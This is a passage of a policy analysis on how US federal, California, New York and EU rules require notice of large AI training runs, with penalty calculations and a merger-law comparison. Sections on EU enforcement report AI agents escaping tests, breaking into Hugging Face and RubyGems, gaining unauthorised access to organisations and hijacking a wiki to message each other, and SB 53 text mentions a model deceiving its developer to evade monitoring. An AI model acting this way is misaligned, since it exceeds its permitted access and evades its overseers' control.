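Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, their protections against theft and tampering, who held the parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

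Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run that size would cost about $120,000 to $560,000, so a university laboratory or a small biotechnology company could have crossed the threshold.

The drafting left a loophole because the duty covered planned training, but the threshold referred to any model that "was trained" with that much computation. A developer about to start its first very large run could have argued that it had no such model yet.

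Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second. Such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of full speed. Officials who knew where these clusters were could ask what they were being used for, which would have made a run harder to hide. The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule making American cloud companies report very large runs by foreign customers, but it did not require them to report runs by American customers.

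Biden had no AI statute to use, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to prepare industry for national defence. Commerce argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models and needed to know whether they were available, reliable and secure. Critics thought this stretched the Act. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Act for wartime procurement, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation is an advocacy group that opposed the reports.

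The Act's wording favours Commerce, because in 2003 Congress added an explicit power to gather information for studies of what American industry can supply for defence. But regular reports on companies' future products and safety tests look more like supervision than a study. President Trump revoked the order before any court had decided whether the Act authorised such reports.

### The penalty compared with the cost of a run

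Under the Act, anyone who wilfully fails to file a required report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The penalty is in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*.

The $10,000 fine is about 0.002 percent of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 cost to train. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, renting 10,000 chips costs between $15,000 and $30,000 an hour, so the fine would pay for 20 to 40 minutes.

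A court could probably impose more than this under the general federal law on sentencing. For an offence that carries up to a year in prison, that law allows a fine on an organisation of up to $200,000, or twice what it gained from the offence if that is greater. A fine based on gain could be very large, but prosecutors would have to prove the gain to a jury. That would be hard, because most of what a developer gains by staying silent is the avoidance of delays and leaks.

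In the earlier example, the developer was $30 million better off staying silent. A fine of $10,000 or $200,000 would hardly change that, even if the government were certain to find out.

Prison doesn't fit into the formula, and a year in prison may deter an executive far more than the fine deters the company. But prosecutors would have to show that the failure was wilful. That would be difficult if the developer had expected the run to stay just below the threshold, or could plausibly claim that it had.

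The government can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and a company that disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt. That risk deters open refusal, but it doesn't deter a company from keeping quiet about a run, because officials have to suspect a violation before they can go to court.

### The survey and the proposed quarterly reports

Commerce began by sending a compulsory survey to known developers on 26 January 2024. Raimondo said the survey would make companies tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in *OpenAI and other tech giants*.

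In September 2024 the department proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. Its draft rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), applied to anyone conducting a run above 10^26 FLOP or planning one within six months. This removed the loophole in the order. The department planned a separate survey for biological models.

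A company would have emailed a short notification by the 15th of January, April, July and October, covering the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions about security, ownership and test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

How much warning Commerce received would have depended on when a developer decided on a run relative to the filing dates. Suppose a developer planned to start a run on 1 March. If it had decided on the run by 15 January, Commerce would have learned of it at least 45 days before it began. If it had decided on 16 January, it could have waited to report until 15 April, 45 days after the run began. The draft rule had no waiting period, so the developer could have started on 1 March in either case. A developer with enough chips could have planned, started and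 finished a run between two filing dates.

Companies that had reported once would also have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that they had nothing to report. This might have deterred concealment better than the fine, because a company hiding a run would have had to send the government a false statement. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. But a developer that had never reported would not have had to send a confirmation, so it could have concealed its run without lying.

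Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. Even at $500 an hour, each company would have spent about $170,000 a year, or about 0.3% of the $50 million that notice costs the developer in the example. These figures fit Belfield's claim that the paperwork is cheap.

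### What is known about compliance

Around the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce announced that developers of the most powerful systems had reported their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. Outsiders can't check how complete these reports were, because Commerce treats them as confidential.

The duty also had little time to work. Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, came out a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. xAI probably did much of the training while the duty still applied, but there is no public record of whether xAI reported it to Commerce.

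The companies that reported did so even though the fine for not reporting was tiny, which is some evidence that developers don't respond to money alone. Reporting may also have carried little risk, since Commerce promised confidentiality and the order gave it no power to stop a run. Several large developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, so they had reason to appear cooperative, but a company with something to hide might not have reported.

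Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the proposed rule, which was still not final in November 2024, when its status was last recorded in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Defense Production Act still allows a president to demand reports, so a future administration could restore the requirement without a new statute, although the fine for not complying would be just as small.

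### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which asks officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

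The order contains no request for notice before training. A developer could approach the government while a model is still under development, but the developer chooses when, and officials can't test a model's abilities before it exists. Officials may have asked for earlier contact in the framework, but the White House had no plans to publish it and would show it only to selected companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

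A company that declines to take part breaks no rule. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out. It also notes that developers who take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and that the government's store of sensitive details may attract hackers. In return, developers may get closer help with security.

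The government has other ways to pressure a developer. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary review therefore works as licensing in practice. This fairly describes the pressure on a company about to release a model, because losing access to customers would cost it far more than any fine under the Defense Production Act.

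The effect of this pressure on disclosure is less clear, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how such interventions affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might cooperate early to avoid having its model blocked. It might also conclude that showing officials a dangerous ability would give them a reason to block the model. Neither possibility gives a developer much reason to announce a run before it begins.

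### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They signed it amid public concern over a series of hacks by rogue OpenAI agents.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

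Monitoring during training could detect a dangerous ability months before release, which makes the Accord more useful than a review of finished models alone. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the signatories did not promise to tell the government about planned or current runs or to share their monitoring results with it.

They have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the published milestones concerns notice of training.

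The Accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A company can refuse to sign it, or sign and later ignore it, without penalty. A signatory that falsely told customers it was following the Accord might face a deception claim under consumer law. It could still start a new run without giving notice, because it never promised to give any.

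The signatories left open turning the commitments into law "over time". Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would require risk management, stronger corporate governance and outside evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Congressional Research Service lists two more proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules on transparency and security testing. These summaries mention no duty to announce a training run. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will need to be reintroduced.

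### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a compulsory law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million count as large and have more duties.

Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. They must review it every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework describes the company's general methods, so it need not mention any particular run.

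Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, on topics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers' reports must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months unless they tell the office they will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries can alert officials to an unreleased model, but usually after most of its training is over.

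All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Some of these incidents could happen during training. For example, a developer would have to report a model that deceived it to evade monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers don't have to file these reports for training runs without a critical safety incident.

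Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, so members of the public can't sue over a missing report. The penalties apply only to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Legislature amended the bill before passing it to reduce that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept the assessments of internal models out of public reports.

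A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework. If it promised in that framework to notify the government before each large run, the promise would become enforceable in California, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out.

California nearly regulated the start of training with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before they began training a very large model, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, or 30 percent for a repeated violation. For a run like Grok 4's, a 10 percent penalty could have reached $49 million. But the penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the bill would not have punished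 a developer merely for failing to report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

As amended, it also uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish a safety framework and information about the models they release. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners. The office will therefore know which companies might be conducting very large runs, but the statement doesn't give the dates of any run.

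The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million.

The table applies the federal and state rules to one training run by a large developer. The run lasts from 1 March to 31 May, nothing goes wrong, and the developer releases the model on 1 September.

| Rule | When the government must learn of the run, at the latest | Maximum penalty for missing that date |
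|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 with the proposed quarterly reports | 15 January if already planned, otherwise 15 April | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act |
| Order 14409 | No date | None |
| White House Accord | No date | None |
| California's SB 53 | 1 September, from the published report | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 September, from the published report | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |

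If the developer abandoned the model in June without using it or having an incident, it would not have to report the model to either state.

Regulating release instead has some advantages. A finished model's abilities are easier to measure than a planned model's, and most people can't use a model until its developer releases it. Developers also avoid revealing their plans to competitors. But thieves can steal a model before release, and a model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it. A government that learns of the model in September has also lost six months it could have used to prepare.

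### Whistleblowers

Hundreds of people may know about a very large run, and any of them could reveal it. In the formula, whistleblowers raise d, the chance that somebody discovers the failure to give notice. Suppose 200 employees know about an unlawful omission and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. The true figure could be far lower, because colleagues share loyalties and a fear of losing their jobs.

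SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal costs. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors on the reports quarterly.

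The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules the chips may know the exact start date of a run but not be covered. The Legislature also removed contractors from the bill. California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to the authorities. New York's general labour law protects employees who report to a public body suspected violations or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

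Because neither state requires notice of training, an employee who reveals only that a run has begun is not reporting a violation. Without evidence of serious danger, that employee may have no protection and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. If Order 14110 were still in force, an employee who told the authorities that the company had omitted a run from its federal reports would have a much stronger claim to protection under California's general law.

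A state that required notice and could count on whistleblowers would still need a penalty larger than $1 million. Even if discovery were certain, a $1 million fine would take away only a thirtieth of the $30 million that the developer in the example gains by staying silent.

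## The European Union's two-week notice rule

The European Union requires developers to give notice of large training runs, unlike California and New York. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, of a model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in training. The two weeks can begin before training starts. The Commission has been able to fine developers for failing to notify it since 2 August 2026, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model kept for internal use.

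### What starts the two weeks

The AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the wording of the duty as of July 2026. A provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger makes this a duty of advance notice, but the article doesn't explain how certain the provider has to be that the model will meet the requirement.

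The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. Notice may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. Since companies reserve their chips before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

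Suppose a developer plans to start a run on 1 March. If it makes its estimate on 10 January, it must file by 24 January, five weeks before the run. If it makes the estimate on 28 February, it could argue that it has until 14 March, almost two weeks into the run. Some runs would be over by then. At a third of full speed, 100,000 of the A100 chips described earlier would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 11 days.

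The Commission has a good argument against a developer that calculates so late. A company that reserved 100,000 chips in the autumn could foresee the total then, and it must notify the Commission without delay, within two weeks at most. But the Commission would need the company's internal plans to win that argument.

### What to count and what to report

A provider can estimate the computation from its hardware or from the design of the model. The European Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up at 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Providers below the threshold must keep monitoring their computing use and notify the Commission if they learn that they will cross the threshold.

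The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly available, even data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any "parent" model used in distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

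The exception for distillation could matter a good deal because a company could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model that it keeps to itself, then sell a small model distilled from it whose own training stays below the threshold. The Commission might argue that the two are legally the same model. Its guidelines treat whatever a provider develops from one large run as a single model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. They don't explain how this fits with the exception.

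The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at the number. This estimate is only one of the eight items Belfield wants developers to disclose. If the estimate is based on hardware, the description may also reveal how many chips the developer will use and for how long. But the provider doesn't have to state when the run begins, how it will monitor the model during training, or who will test it.

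### Training continues after the notice

Article 52 sets no waiting period and requires no approval, so a developer can start its run on the day it files or continue one already under way. The Commission may then ask for information, test the model, request safeguards, or have the provider restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Restriction or withdrawal would hurt a company that wants to sell the model, but the Commission cannot use this power to stop a run.

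The provider of a model above the threshold must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties begin when the model meets the condition for the class, so a provider can't legally postpone them by failing to notify the Commission. But the Commission can't check how a provider treats a model it doesn't know about.

A provider that thinks its model is harmless can say so in its notice. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, which should supply actual or forecast test results to show that the model won't be among the most advanced. Planned safeguards don't count, because a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission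 again if the facts change substantially.

This procedure gives some developers a reason to file. A company just above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can now reasonably argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, since Grok 4's training run in 2025 was already about fifty times that size. If the argument succeeded, the company would be exempt from the extra duties.

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it. The provider then loses the chance to argue against designation "with its notification". Article 52 also lets providers ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if the Commission designated the model on the basis of its capabilities or impact, not because of a missed notice.

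### How large the fine could be

The European Commission states that it may fine a provider for failing to notify, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for failing to give notice only if the failure was intentional or negligent, and the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. The Commission may also reduce the fine if the provider has carried out commitments under the Union's voluntary code of practice for these models.

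Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine for a missed notice about a Gemini model would be about $12 billion, or 12,000 times the maximum for a first violation in California or New York.

Whether such a fine deters a developer from failing to file depends on the chance of discovery and on how much of the maximum the Commission would impose. In the earlier example, notice cost the developer $50 million, half of it from delay. The European rule involves no wait, so the remaining cost is $25 million for leaks and the risk of losing the run. That is probably too high for so short a notice. Suppose also that filing saves the developer nothing in damages. The table shows how likely discovery would have to be for filing to be cheaper. The last column assumes a fine of 3 percent of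 the maximum, roughly the share that DuPont paid in cash to the EPA.

| Developer's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed at the maximum | Chance needed at 3 percent of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | €15 million | Fine is too small even if discovery is certain | Fine is too small |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 8 percent | Fine is too small |
| $400 billion | $12 billion | 0.2 percent | 7 percent |

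The fine is weakest against a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. Such a company can afford a run far above the threshold, but a percentage of its turnover would be a small fine. A fine based on the cost of the run, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, would avoid this problem.

Political pressure may keep fines well below the maximum. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The first fine under the AI Act would probably draw a similar response if it were imposed on an American developer.

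The duty to notify took effect a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching it. Developers that were training or planning a very large model on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and it promised in its guidelines to fine providers that were "not fully compliant on that date". A developer could therefore have waited until July 2026 to notify, with little risk of a fine.

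### Models that a developer keeps for itself

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 52 applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. Read literally, the Act does not require a company to give notice while it is still training a model.

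That reading can't be right for models meant for sale. Almost every very large model crosses the threshold before its release, so the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have almost no use. A recital to the Act, which helps courts interpret it, also says that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duty to manage risks applies from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A Commission answer to developers' questions likewise says that the notice duty arises when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

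The Commission has a weaker case for requiring notice of models that a company plans to keep for internal use. In its guidelines, it expects notice from companies that train a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The table shows how these rules apply to a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

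| What the developer plans to do with the model | Whether it must notify, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Sell access to it in Europe | Yes |
| Run the safety filters of a chatbot that it sells in Europe | Yes, if the filters are essential to the chatbot |
| Screen job applicants in Europe | Yes, because this affects their rights |
| Do research on how to build better models | Probably not |
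| Sell access only outside Europe | Probably not |

Some of the people who wrote the law think it reaches less far. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejects this. He told the news agency AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the internal market. Both positions appear in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

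Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around a product's release to the market, so it is hard to apply to an unreleased model that has already broken into someone's systems.

Regnier's answer doesn't help much with advance notice, because a loss of control happens to a model already in training or testing, whereas under Article 52 the Commission is supposed to learn of a plan. The Commission has the better argument about models meant for sale, because the wording of the notice duty supports it. The members of parliament are probably right about models used only for research.

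A developer can exploit this difference because the duty depends on what the developer intends. It could describe a run as research, complete it, and later decide to sell the model. It would then have to notify the Commission, but the training would already be over. The Commission could try to prove that the company meant to sell the model all along, and it would often be right, since few companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they don't hope to earn money from. But a model can also earn money indirectly. If a company uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its products, lawyers could argue for years about whether that use is "essential" to those products.

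### The first months of enforcement

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough. It first used those powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers requests for information.

Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, dates those requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but the note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date must be closer to the truth, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* already quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on requests sent that week. According to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations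 à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they guard against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent other requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying. The published topics don't include whether a developer has given notice of its training runs.

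In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

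The Commission now plans formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

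These cases concern risk management rather than missed notices, but they may settle whether the Act covers internal research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during such research. Several lawyers think the Act's research exclusion exempts this testing. If a court agreed with them, the Commission would find it harder to demand notice of a model before its release, whereas a ruling for the Commission would give developers less reason to label a run as research.

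### Incidents that companies did not report

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but what triggers this duty is unclear. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in general and two days for the most severe cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July break-ins before the public learned of them, according to officials cited by The Financial Express. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

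An earlier incident had gone unreported. In May, OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its systems used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

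In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to message each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki fits neither category well. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it was late.

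The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly serious, and the Commission heard about it quickly. Of the two incidents that were harder to classify, one led to no formal report and the other to a report of unknown date. Three incidents at one company can't prove that the unclear reporting trigger caused this difference. OpenAI may not have linked its systems to the RubyGems incident until long after May, and it was still investigating what its agents had done during training. But the pattern is similar to what happened under the American chemicals law, whose reporting duty many companies read narrowly.

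The threshold for notice of a training run is a number, so it is clearer than the threshold for reporting a serious incident. It is less clear when the developer "knew" the run would meet the threshold, and whether the model counts as research. A company that prefers not to notify will be tempted to settle both questions in its own favour.

### Finding a run that nobody reported

No failure to give notice under Article 52 appears in the Commission's announcements or in the press reports on its first months of enforcement. This is weak evidence that every developer has complied, because a training run that goes well has no victim to report it, whereas RubyGems noticed that something was uploading malicious files.

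Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders could compare the list with the models they know to be very large. If a model is missing, its developer may have failed to notify the Commission or may have persuaded it that the model posed no systemic risk. The comparison would not reveal models that nobody outside the company had heard of.

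The AI Office has few people to look for such models. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows.

Enforcing the notice rule depends partly on people inside the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool through which people who work with providers can report possible violations. An engineer who reports an unnotified run is in a stronger position under European law than in California, because the missing notice is itself a violation. But if the company calls the model research, the engineer can't be sure that notice was required. Many of these engineers work in the United States, where European law can do little to stop their employer from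 firing them.

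## Merger notification as a duty with a waiting period and its own fines

The United States and the European Union both require companies planning a large merger to give notice of the deal and wait while officials review it. Companies that go ahead too soon must pay a fine, even if the merger harms no one. None of the AI rules described so far combines notice, a waiting period and a fine for not waiting. A developer that has filed its European notice, for example, can keep training while the Commission reads it.

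### Who must file and how long they wait

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both the buyer and the seller in a large enough deal to file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. The basic threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, and filing costs at least $35,000, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees* (2026). The agencies then have 30 days to investigate, as Legal Dive explains, and longer if they ask for more information. After that, the companies can complete the merger unless the agencies persuade a court to block it.

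The European Union's Merger Regulation comes closer to requiring approval, because companies can't complete a merger until the Commission clears it or misses its deadline. The regulation mainly covers companies with a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, at least two of which have more than €250 million of turnover in the Union. The first review takes 25 working days and an in-depth one at least 90 more. In practice the process can last a year or longer, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). "Gun-jumping" is lawyers' term for going ahead with a merger too soon.

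An American company that breaks the rules owes up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, and its officers and directors can be liable too. The maximum normally rises with inflation every January. In 2026, the White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left the statistics agency without price data for October 2025 (Vought (2026), *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The European maximum is 10 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, more than three times the percentage in the AI Act.

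In a court complaint printed in the Federal Register (2025), American officials explained that companies must wait before merging because it may be difficult to restore competition completely afterward. They added that Congress wanted a process in which nobody has to decide before filing whether the deal is illegal. A compute threshold has the same advantage, since a developer can count its FLOP without judging whether the model is dangerous.

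### Companies that filed but did not wait

That complaint concerned a July 2021 agreement by two oil companies, Verdun and its sister company XCL, to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. They filed the forms, but the contract gave them immediate control over much of EP's business. XCL stopped EP's new drilling on the day of signing and let it resume about three weeks later, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate. EP also had to seek approval for spending above $250,000, and its staff sent XCL and Verdun daily reports on production and sales.

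The violation lasted 94 days. In January 2025, more than three years after the conduct, the companies agreed to pay $5,684,377, or 0.4 percent of the purchase price. This was a record for this kind of breach, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating Antitrust Pre-Transaction Notification*. The government accepted less than the maximum, partly because the companies were willing to settle. It asked the court to make the settlement final that May, according to the docket in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC, et al* (2025).

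During the negotiations, XCL's executives pointed out that their side's deposit would more than cover the damage to the seller if stopping the drilling delayed production by 60 days. A penalty of under $6 million would hardly have mattered in a $1.4 billion deal. The prospect of an investigation seems to have affected them more, since they gave back some of the control when it arose.

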